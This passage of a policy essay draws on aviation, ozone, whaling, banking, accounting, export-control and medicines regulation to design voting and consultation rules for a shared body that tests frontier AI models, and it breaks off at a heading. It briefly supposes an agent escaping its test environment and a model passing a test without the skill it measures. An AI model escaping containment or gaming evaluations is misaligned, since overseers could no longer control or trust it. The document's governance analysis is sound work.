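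Notification works only if governments know and admit their own shortcomings. ICAO has therefore audited its members' safety oversight since 1999 and publishes results. After a 2015 audit found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its public warning in 2017. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, so the audit's effect depended on other governments acting on it.

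A shared evaluation body could use the same combination for test methods. Members would follow a new method unless they publicly notified a difference, and auditors would check whether national testing offices did what their governments had reported. In the earlier case of conflicting American and European verdicts, the Europeans would at least learn whether the Americans had allowed fewer attempts. They might find it harder to act on that information than Japan and South Korea did, because an airport can turn away an aircraft, but people may still be able to reach a model hosted abroad.

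### Binding votes on the ozone layer

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further than aviation law because a majority of its members can change every member's obligations. The treaty limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its drafters expected the science to improve, so they included a procedure for "adjustments", which lets members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty without negotiating a new one.

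Under Article 2(9), the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. That majority must include more than half of the voting developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5, and more than half of the other voting members. The decision binds all members, with no right to opt out. Unless members decide otherwise, it takes effect six months after the official notification.

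The procedure is fast for international law. Members adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The original treaty required a two-thirds majority whose members accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few industrial countries used most of those chemicals, so they could block a change. The parties later replaced the consumption test with the double majority, which requires separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*). Stricter limits then needed support from both groups, so neither could impose them on the other.

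Developing countries received help with complying as well as votes. The London Amendment created a fund to meet the agreed extra costs of complying and let qualifying countries delay their cuts by ten years. If a country could not comply because the promised money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat, and other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem. These terms made being outvoted easier to accept, because a new limit would come with time and money to meet it. An AI body that wanted poorer members to apply its tests might similarly have to pay for their testers and computing power.

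The power to bind dissenters is also narrow. The majority can tighten limits on chemicals already on the treaty's lists, but adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members used both procedures at their 1997 meeting in Montreal. The United Nations informed governments that the adjustments were due to take effect automatically six months after notification, while the amendment had to wait for ratifications. Governments setting up an AI body could similarly let a majority tighten the threshold for a risk that all members had already agreed to regulate, such as hacking skill, but require fresh consent before the body regulated a new risk, such as a model's power to persuade.

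The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on adjustments but does not make policy. Governments ask it for technical and economic information, such as whether industry has a workable substitute for a chemical. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which contains the panel's terms of reference, bars it from recommending policy or judging national plans. Governments nominate the panel's members, but the members serve as individuals and take no instructions. They write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. Governments then decide how quickly to cut, and their votes do not alter the panel's findings. An AI body could divide the work between experts and governments in the same way.

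Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol binds governments that are outvoted on an adjustment to its ozone controls. But by most accounts, members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a government would behave after losing a vote. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise. Industry was also developing substitutes for many of the chemicals, which made limits easier to accept than they may be for an AI company told to delay its main product.

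National courts can weaken a binding decision too. *The New International Law Makers?* (Wiersema, 2013) describes how treaty members often make collective decisions without each state's consent or an opt-out for dissenters. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that such decisions under the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, were not law that American courts could enforce. An AI body could face the same problem if a government promised to follow its decisions but never gave a national regulator the power to apply them to developers.

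### When members leave

A government that cannot block a decision or opt out of it can still leave the body. Whaling is a useful comparison because two countries that opposed the same decision ended up in different legal positions.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. Norway objected to the 1982 suspension of commercial whaling and kept its objection. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has remained a member. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure, including a threat to its fishing rights in US waters. For the next three decades it hunted whales under scientific research permits and kept asking the Commission to allow limited commercial hunting. Members rejected its last proposal in September 2018 by 41 votes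 to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left on 30 June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

An opt-out may therefore keep a dissatisfied government in the organization. Norway's whalers kept hunting, but its officials still took part in the International Whaling Commission's work and could hear other members' objections. Two countries are too few to prove this, and Japan stayed for more than 30 years after withdrawing its objection, so losing an opt-out need not lead quickly to exit. Japan's departure also benefited the Commission's majority, because Japan ended its Antarctic hunts and confined its whaling to its own waters.

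The Montreal Protocol makes leaving expensive by requiring members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, although members can exempt an outsider that meets the same limits. A country that left to keep producing would lose most of its export market. Every member of the United Nations has joined, though the Protocol's fund for developing countries and the availability of substitutes probably also helped.

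Trade restrictions would be harder to use against a country that hosts frontier developers. Other members may depend on its models, so cutting off trade could hurt them more than it would hurt the departing host. The threat would be credible only if developers needed the remaining members' market, and those members had acceptable models of their own or were willing to wait for safer ones.

### Ten governments vote on a stricter test

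Suppose a shared evaluation body has ten member governments, three of which host frontier developers. Its experts propose a stricter hacking test. The seven other governments vote for the test and all three hosts vote against it.

The table shows the result under four rules. The double majority follows the ozone model, which requires two-thirds of all votes and more than half of each group. Tacit acceptance follows the aviation model. Two-thirds must first adopt the test, a majority of members can then stop it by objecting, and any member can opt out by giving notice that its own practice differs.

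| Rule | What the test needs | Result | Who is bound by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | Fails | Nobody |
| Two-thirds majority | 7 votes | Passes | All ten members |
| Double majority | 7 votes, including at least 2 hosts and 4 others | Fails | Nobody |
| Tacit acceptance | 7 votes, then fewer than 6 objections | Takes effect | The seven supporters, and any host that does not opt out |

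Under consensus, the old test stays in place and all ten members can comply with it, but a single host can block the change. UN climate negotiations have had this problem for decades because governments never agreed on a voting rule. The Energy Mix describes the result as a de facto veto for every country and attributes it to efforts by oil producers such as Saudi Arabia. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* reports that donor countries, especially the United States and France, also wanted consensus on climate finance, while developing countries wanted votes. A government that expects to be outvoted on an issue has a reason to prefer consensus.

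If a decision requires a two-thirds majority, the seven supporters have exactly enough votes. The decision would legally bind the host governments, but their compliance is doubtful. The European Community accepted retaliatory tariffs to keep its ban on hormone-treated beef, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission. A host government could resist more quietly by remaining a member and telling its developers that they need not hand over unreleased models. The seven supporters could then test models only after they went on sale, when the best time to fix them had passed.

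Tacit acceptance can still help the supporters of a stricter test when the host governments opt out. The three hosts are too few to stop the test, so they notify differences and keep the old one. The seven governments that apply the stricter test have no frontier developers, but they can make passing it a condition of sale. Many developers would probably run the test to keep their customers if the seven included a market as large as the EU, but they may ignore it if all seven markets are small. Buyers could at least learn from the public notices which models had passed only the older test.

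Under a double majority rule, the proposal fails because no host supports it. The seven supporters now have to win over two hosts, so no single host could block the test. They might do this by accepting 10 attempts per task instead of 20 or by paying for the additional testing. If the test passed on those terms, most of the governments that can make developers cooperate would have consented to it, so it would have the best chance of compliance in all ten countries.

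The drawback is that two hosts acting together could protect their companies indefinitely by blocking tougher tests. This would do less harm if the existing test were already demanding. Under the ozone treaty, agreed cuts continued on schedule while governments argued about faster ones, and Article 2(11) lets any member apply stricter limits at home. An AI body could give its members the same freedom and write a timetable for tougher tests into its charter. The hosts could then block faster changes, but not those they agreed to when they joined.

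None of these voting rules is well suited to judging a particular model. If the ten governments voted on whether an American model had reached the threshold, the United States would be judging one of its own companies. The Chicago Convention bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, and an AI body could copy that rule. But the other two host governments could still vote, and their own companies would gain if a rival were delayed.

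## Consulting those affected before a testing rule is adopted

A voting rule determines which governments must agree to a new test. Developers, independent testers and security researchers have no vote, though they often know things that government delegates don't. A seven-to-three vote to adopt a hacking test doesn't make the test well designed. Consultation can expose design faults while the text is easy to change, and it gives the losing side less reason to complain that nobody listened.

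### The steps of a full consultation

The table sets out a full consultation for a new test. A verdict on a single model needs something different, closer to a hearing.

| Step | What the evaluation body does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announces that it is considering a new test, and when it will decide | People hearing of the plan after the main choices are made |
| Draft with reasons | Publishes the method, the evidence and the options it rejected | Comments that miss the point because the aim was unclear |
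| Comment period | Gives everyone a fixed time to respond | Decisions that reflect only the views of people with private access |
| Trial | Runs the draft test on existing models and reports results and costs | A test that works on paper but not in practice |
| Published response | Publishes the comments and answers the main objections | Officials quietly dropping an awkward objection |
| Revised draft | Consults again if the changes are large | A final rule that no outsider has examined |
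| Review after adoption | Checks whether the test did what it was for | A mistaken or outdated rule surviving by habit |

Accounting has one of the most detailed versions of this procedure. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body, writes rules that many countries require companies to follow. Its members are unelected, so it relies heavily on its procedure to gain acceptance. The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) requires the IASB and a sister board for sustainability reporting to debate proposals in public, publish a draft for comment, and consider both the letters they receive and whether to consult again. The boards can skip public hearings or field trials, but they have to explain why to an oversight committee.

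That committee reviews the procedure a board has followed before it issues any new standard, but has no say over the technical content. An AI body could divide responsibility the same way, so that governments could check its fairness without rewriting its tests. However, the committee does not normally verify what the boards tell it, and relies on their open meetings to expose false claims.

The Handbook also limits attendance at private meetings on technical matters. On a board of 14, no more than five members may attend, because a standard needs nine votes and six members could block it. The boards ask investors for their views through surveys and meetings, because investors send fewer comment letters than their interest in the rules would suggest. An AI body would have the same difficulty with hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a cyberattack but are unlikely to comment on how many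 attempts a model should get at a hacking task.

Trials of draft rules take time. EFRAG (2025), which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, reported growing difficulty in collecting feedback and recruiting companies for field tests within the comment period. It wanted the standard-setting boards to be able to allow 180, 270 or even 360 days for complex proposals. An AI body could probably finish its trials faster, because it can run a draft test on models already on sale without waiting for companies to volunteer.

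### CAISI's draft guidance

On 30 January 2026, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, put part of this procedure into practice by publishing draft guidance on automated benchmarks. These are fixed sets of tasks that a computer gives to a model and scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covered how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI accepted comments by email for 60 days, in any form, including bullet points. It asked which practices were missing or wrong, which were established and which still emerging, and when a different kind of evaluation would be more useful.

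The replies raised different kinds of questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on the reliability of AI agents. A coalition of 18 civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, wanted civil rights principles to become explicit requirements and asked for benchmarks specific to areas such as housing and lending, according to EPIC (2026), one of its members. A measurement office can assess the Princeton findings on their scientific merits, but the coalition's requests rest on a value judgement about which harms matter enough to test for.

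CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, although they might be subject to public disclosure. The Princeton and coalition letters are public because their senders released them. Without the other comments, a reader of the final guidance cannot tell whether CAISI changed a passage at a developer's request or ignored a good objection. The accounting boards, by contrast, put every comment letter on their website.

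NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has gone further on other occasions. It released an earlier guideline on the misuse of AI models as a second public draft and asked for comments by 15 March 2025, according to its *Guidelines* (2024).

The timing was also awkward, because the Network published its own consensus on automated evaluations on 13 February, two weeks into the comment period. NIST said this consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. Network members had discussed the practices with invited companies and technical organisations in San Diego the previous December. The consensus was preliminary and listed open questions, so later comments could still change it, but people who wrote to CAISI in March were commenting on ideas that ten members had already broadly accepted.

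### Security researchers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree by consensus on which weapons and "dual-use" goods need an export licence. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets around a device's defences to extract data or take control. A joint comment from civil society groups, published by EFF (2015), explained that governments wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance technology to repressive regimes. The groups supported that aim but warned that the controls could also restrict security research and testing tools.

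Security researchers break into systems to find flaws before criminals do. Suppose a researcher in Canada discovers a flaw in a German company's software and emails the company an explanation of how to exploit it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 export controls covered technology for developing intrusion software, so the email might have needed an export licence, leaving the flaw unfixed while an official considered the application. Governments had negotiated the controls in private, with little input from security researchers.

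In the United States, those people got their first formal chance to comment 17 months later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule to implement the control on 20 May 2015 and took comments until 20 July. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* calls the response a "deluge". Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule was too broad and too vague, and that it would damage American cyber-defence companies. The bureau had tried to clarify the rule by publishing answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) thought the answers made it neither narrower nor clearer.

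Officials responded by saying in late July that they would issue a second draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015), a law firm's account. But redrafting the American rule could not fix the international text, which other members had already started to apply. The European Union had added the control to its list at the end of 2014. In 2016 the United States asked the other members to reopen the text, and it brought outside technical experts into its delegation. Members did not reach full agreement until December 2017, when they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command and control intrusion software. The United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

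The American comment period kept the 2015 draft from taking effect, but it came too late to prevent the renegotiation. A shared AI body could avoid this by having every member consult at home on the same draft before any government votes on it.

### Three drafts of a banking rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had consulted far more thoroughly a decade earlier, and critics still accused it of serving the biggest banks. The Committee, made up of central banks and regulators, sets standards for bank capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before a bank fails. Its 1988 standard, Basel I, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The weights were crude, and banks learned to take more risk without holding more capital.

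The Committee announced a review in 1998. Its aims included keeping at least the existing level of capital in the banking system and making competition between banks more equal. The Committee published consultative papers in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and asked banks to calculate how the proposals would change the capital they had to hold. It issued the new standard, Basel II, in June 2004. Cornford notes in *Basel II* that the 2001 paper was the first to describe the basic components in detail.

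Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that large international banks had captured the process by then. They wanted permission to estimate their own credit risk with internal models, which would let them hold less capital. Their lobby, the Institute of International Finance, had close personal ties to the Committee and set up a group to advise it before negotiations began. The 1999 paper gave internal models only a few paragraphs, and research by economists at the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve cast doubt on them. But by mid-2000, after heavy lobbying, every member of the Committee supported the models.

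Smaller banks learned of the approach when the 2001 paper appeared. A vice-president of an American community banking association told Lall that it was "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China also objected, but Lall found only minor changes to the credit risk rules between 2001 and 2004. He thinks this is because early choices become harder to reverse as regulators and companies invest in them, which gives whoever arrives first the most influence. He expects this advantage to matter most where no legislature can effectively reject the result, as with highly technical rules.

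The impact studies support his view that Basel II missed its aims. A study published in 2006 found that banks using the advanced models would need up to 26.7% less capital, while those on the standard approach would need 1.7% more. An American study found that banks using advanced models would need 15.5% less on average. Both studies appeared after the Committee issued the standard in 2004. American regulators could still delay Basel II at home and limit how far a bank's capital could fall in the first years, but a trial with such results would have been more useful before then.

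Kevin Young studied the same negotiations and found less industry influence. In *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012), he draws on archives and interviews to conclude that lobbyists had unprecedented access but often failed to get what they wanted, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. For his doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), he used case histories and statistical analysis to compare lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. He found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, but that success depended on a fragile combination of conditions, none of which was enough alone.

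These findings conflict less than their labels suggest. Lall concentrated on internal models, trading risks and securitisation (the packaging of loans for sale to investors), three areas where the final rules matched what large financial firms had asked for. This is good evidence that the firms won important arguments, but weak evidence of how often they lost. The match also doesn't prove that lobbying caused the rules, since regulators had their own reasons to want capital requirements to reflect risk more closely. Young's comparison includes defeats, so it is a better guide to how often lobbying works, though an industry that loses most of its campaigns can still win the most important ones.

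Later evidence suggests that companies also gain influence through their own governments. *The political economy of financial regulation* used leaked records of votes on Basel II and Basel III. A regulator's probability of opposing a proposal rose by 30% if its country's leading bank opposed it. Publishing comment letters would not reveal this kind of influence unless the body also published how each member voted. The influence could be stronger in AI, since a host government may have only two or three frontier developers to listen to.

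The Basel Committee has since become more open. In 2009 it grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, including China, India and South Africa, and its 2013 charter required public consultation on its standards. Lall thinks the same early access weakened Basel III, which the enlarged Committee agreed on in 2010. This looks too harsh, because Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. But the financial crisis had given regulators a strong reason to resist the banks, so wider membership may explain little of the increase.

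An AI body would do best to involve outsiders before it writes the first draft, when choices are still easy to change. It could publish a list of its meetings with developers from the day it starts work on a test, and pay independent testers for the time they spend responding. Lall draws on work by Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, who argue that open procedures do not prevent capture if the people harmed lack information, expertise and money.

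### An accounting change made in days

In October 2008 the IASB abandoned its consultation procedure altogether. Its rules required banks to value many assets at current market prices, which were collapsing. American rules let banks move some assets out of that category in rare circumstances, but the IASB's did not. On 7 October EU finance ministers called for European companies to get the same treatment as their competitors, according to a Commission statement republished by Mondo Visione (2008).

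Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, described what followed to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008). The European Commission had legislation ready to change Europe's version of the standard by deleting the restriction on moving assets. Tweedie called this a "blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The trustees who oversaw the board agreed to suspend the normal procedure. The board considered an eight-day consultation but decided there was no time for it, and changed the standard on 13 October. It had checked the text with the American standard-setter, the US securities regulator and the large accounting firms. EFRAG skipped its own public consultation and endorsed the change the next day, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*.

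Within a month Tweedie told Parliament that the board had made a mistake in the transition rules. "That is what happens when you do not consult", he said. The board had to issue a second amendment in November to clarify when the change took effect.

The damage to trust was harder to repair. Tweedie estimated that 113 countries used the board's standards, and many of them had no warning of the change. When he visited the United States, people asked him whether he ran a European body. The concession didn't satisfy the Commission either. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) lists three more requests that the Commission sent on 27 October. Tweedie told the MPs that he had considered resigning.

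He still thought that refusing would have been worse. The Commission's plan would have let banks move assets without telling anyone, while the board's version made them disclose what they had moved. He also feared that a European breakaway would end American interest in common standards. If he was right, the board gave up some of its credibility to survive, and that may have been reasonable. Its mistake was having no emergency procedure ready. Russell Picot, who spoke for British banks, told MPs that the board needed a fast track that still included consultation.

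The board's trustees later adopted something close to this. In exceptional circumstances, the IASB can now shorten its comment period below the usual minimum if 75% of the trustees approve, but it cannot eliminate the period. After the October change, board member John Hill also promised no more changes without proper procedure, according to the trade magazine The Accountant. Such promises are valuable because they let officials tell a powerful government that they have no authority to do what it asks.

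### Keeping pace with AI

An AI body would often face this kind of pressure because the models it tests change so quickly. One measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles about every four months, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in June. At that rate, task length would double six times in two years. If a standard took that long to develop, models that handled one-hour tasks when experts started work on it would have been succeeded by models that handled 64-hour tasks by the time it was adopted.

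| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's comment period | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| Latest revision of the accounting Handbook, from draft to approval | 15 months | 13 times |
| Typical ICAO standard | 2 years | 64 times |
| Wassenaar control, from adoption to correction | 4 years | About 4,100 times |
| Basel II, from first paper to final standard | 5 years | About 33,000 times |

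The larger figures are simple arithmetic rather than forecasts, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR, the research group that developed the measure, warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The comparison does show that comment periods are a small part of the problem. A two-month comment period lasts half of one doubling time, whereas Basel II took five years, mainly because regulators and banks disagreed about its content.

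Some parts of a testing rule also become outdated much faster than others. A duty to record every step an agent takes, or to report the number of attempts, could stay useful for years, while a set of hacking tasks may be too easy within months. A body could therefore put the lasting duties in a main rule that goes through every step in the first table, and keep the tasks in an annex that its experts can replace after a few weeks' notice. Governments and developers would first comment on the procedure for replacing tasks, including how hard the new ones may be. Otherwise the experts could tighten a threshold without a vote by choosing easier tasks, since more models would then reach it.

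### Emergency rules that expire

Sometimes even a few weeks of consultation would be too long. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment in a way that existing tests would have missed, and several developers plan to release similar models within a month. The body could adopt a new test at once and have it lapse after 180 days unless members confirm it. The body would publish its reasons immediately and a full draft by day 30, take comments until day 90, publish its response by day 130, and hold the confirmation vote before day 180.

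Such a rule would have partly helped the IASB in 2008. The board could have met the Commission's deadline and then found the transition mistake through public comments. Other countries would have known they would get a say. But banks would already have moved assets, and undoing this during a crisis would have been painful. The Commission could also have repeated its threat before the confirmation vote.

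A temporary rule can become permanent in the same way. By day 180 developers will have built the new test into their work, and those that passed will have little reason to want it changed. The objection is strongest when an emergency rule holds back a release, because a company that falls six months behind a rival cannot recover that time if the rule turns out to be wrong. An emergency power would be easier to accept if it let the body demand a test and a report, but not lower the threshold at which a release must wait.

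An expiry date also shifts the burden of persuasion from a rule's critics to its supporters. The Wassenaar control stayed in force until every member agreed to amend it, so those who wanted a correction had to persuade them all. If it had been due to lapse after a year, its supporters would have needed a consensus to keep it, and researchers' complaints would have had much more influence. But one government could also have ended a useful control by refusing to confirm it. In the ten-member body with a double majority, two of the three host governments could let any emergency test lapse.

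On balance, rules that expire are better than acting without consultation or waiting for it to finish. They need a high voting threshold for declaring an emergency, such as the 75% that the accounting trustees require, and a ban on repeated renewals. One extension might be reasonable if the body has published the comments and its response but members need longer to agree on a permanent text.

### Consulting on tests that must stay secret

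A consultation can cover most of what people want to argue about without revealing the test questions or any dangerous material. For a hacking test, the body could publish its whole method except the tasks, along with how long each task takes a human expert and how often repeated tests of the same model gave different results.

CAISI's draft guidance covered methods without disclosing a live test. NIST's evaluation programme of July 2026 is similar. It withholds test data from developers but provides common metrics and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme began with models that interpret images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. The American benchmark for hacking, by contrast, is classified.

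Some objections concern the test questions. A chemist may suspect that they test textbook knowledge and reveal little about practical skill. The body could release harmless questions after replacing them, or write sample questions in the same style about a safe subject such as dyes. For questions too dangerous to release, it could ask security-cleared reviewers from several member countries to read the real test and publish their opinion of its quality, including any dissent. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, and a country with no cleared chemists would have to rely on another country's.

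Publishing comments can also be dangerous. A developer may know how a model could pass the test without having the skill being tested, and publishing its letter would reveal the method to everyone else. The body would need to accept such comments in confidence and publish a summary that leaves out the method. It could borrow a safeguard from the accounting Handbook, which lets a board's chair or vice-chair withhold papers that would harm someone if released, but requires staff to report at least once a year how much material was withheld and why.

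## How developers can take part without controlling the rules

Testers need developers' help to write good tests. A developer's engineers know which methods bring out a model's full ability, how much computing power a test will need, and which results probably come from the test setup rather than the model. But developers also gain from weak tests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers' knowledge should inform the rules, but that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

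A developer can also gain from a test that is too demanding. Suppose a full set of tests costs €5 million per model. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion would spend 0.025% of its revenue to test one model, while a rival with €50 million would spend 10%. The larger company might believe the tests are necessary and still benefit if the rival cannot afford them. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but an AI regulator could also come to serve the largest developers at the expense of the others.

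### Drafting and adopting rules for medicines

Medicines regulators have worked with industry on technical rules since 1990. Until then, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat similar studies because each regulator set its own requirements. At a meeting in Brussels in April 1990, a regulator and an industry association from each region founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to agree on common requirements.

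ICH develops a guideline in five steps, and the companies' role shrinks as the text approaches adoption.

| Step | What happens | Industry's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group of experts writes a technical document | Its experts draft alongside the regulators' experts |
| 2a | Members confirm that there is enough scientific agreement to go on | It takes part in the decision |
| 2b | Regulators turn the document into a draft guideline | None in the decision |
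| 3 | Regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the working group revises the draft | It comments and helps discuss the replies, but only regulators' experts sign the result |
| 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | None in the decision |
| 5 | Each regulator applies the guideline under its own law | Companies follow it when they seek approval for a drug |

Industry members could delay a document at step 2a, because ICH tries to decide by consensus. From step 2b onwards, the regulators control the text, and companies don't vote on the guidelines they will have to follow.

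The final vote gives regulators less control than it seems to, because experts have already made most of the choices. For drugs meant for long-term use, American regulators used to ask companies for 12 months of testing on dogs or other non-rodents, while European regulators accepted six. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months for most cases, after regulators compared earlier studies of different lengths and thought that nine months would reveal nearly all the important harms. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed, who studied ICH's safety guidelines, argued that it had loosened several testing requirements and presented the changes as scientific progress. Both accounts could be right, since the companies saved money and patients may have lost very little. It is harder to know whether American regulators would have accepted nine months if the companies had not taken part in the discussions.

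Industry also once had a larger role in running ICH. The international federation of drug makers provided its secretariat, and all six founding parties signed a draft at step 2 before the public saw it. ICH later split that step so that regulators alone approved the draft guideline. In October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law, with its own secretariat and an Assembly of all its members, and changed its name to the International Council for Harmonisation. Regulators and industry groups from other parts of the world could then apply to join. The regulators of Brazil, China and South Korea have since become members, as has an association of generic drug makers, whose interests often conflict with those of the companies that helped found ICH.

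An AI body could copy these steps, but it would lack some of the conditions that made them work. Medicines regulators could already keep a drug off the market, so a company that walked out of ICH would still have needed their approval. The regulators also employed reviewers who had read confidential studies from many companies and could tell when an industry expert was exaggerating. AI testers have had only a few years to build that kind of knowledge. A shared body would need enough experts of its own to write a usable test without developers before it invites them to draft anything.

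### The European Code of Practice

The European Union let developers comment on its rules for general-purpose models but left the drafting to independent experts. The AI Act states providers' duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The AI Office began consulting on the code on 30 July 2024 and received about 430 responses. Roughly 1,000 participants, from companies, universities, civil society groups and public authorities, joined the process when it opened on 30 September.

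Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, ran four working groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. That deadline is harder to meet for a charity with one AI specialist, who may have time to read only one chapter, than for a large company that can assign a team of lawyers.

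Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission held that the code was addressed mainly to providers, and it had promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

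The Commission had a good reason to hear from providers separately. A company may be willing to tell a few experts how it detects misuse, but not 1,000 people, some of whom work for its rivals. That reason applies to confidential details, but not to general arguments about which risks the code should include. The chairs could have heard those arguments in front of everyone.

Changes between drafts of the code are mixed evidence of the companies' influence. Early drafts required every provider of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. The change suited providers, but it also has a legal explanation, because the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. Industry lobbyists had also criticised mandatory testing by outsiders, but the final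 code still requires a provider to use independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, without a vote by developers. But each company could decide whether to sign, which gave the largest ones something close to a vote, since a code that none of them signed would have been embarrassing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

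Refusing to sign the code did not free a company from the law. Meta and xAI still have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. The Commission could also have written binding rules if the code had failed. These fallbacks limited the companies' bargaining power. A shared body without similar powers would have to offer developers whatever terms would persuade them to sign.

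### A standards body planned by three developers

In the United States, the leading developers have started to plan a body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He suggested basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that he stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair.

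OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

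Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in a Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

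In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's most detailed public statement of its policy, Lehane (2026) promises that the company will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" but does not name the Authority. The September reports describe a working group still discussing who might lead the body. None of them reports a launch, so the Authority was probably still a plan in early December 2026.

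As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre.

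Whom the Authority would cover is just as undecided, and more contentious. It would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably stay outside the first round but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them the cost of early tests, but the three founders would have written the rules before their rivals joined. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. As the head of a rival company, he also has a commercial interest in who does.

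### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

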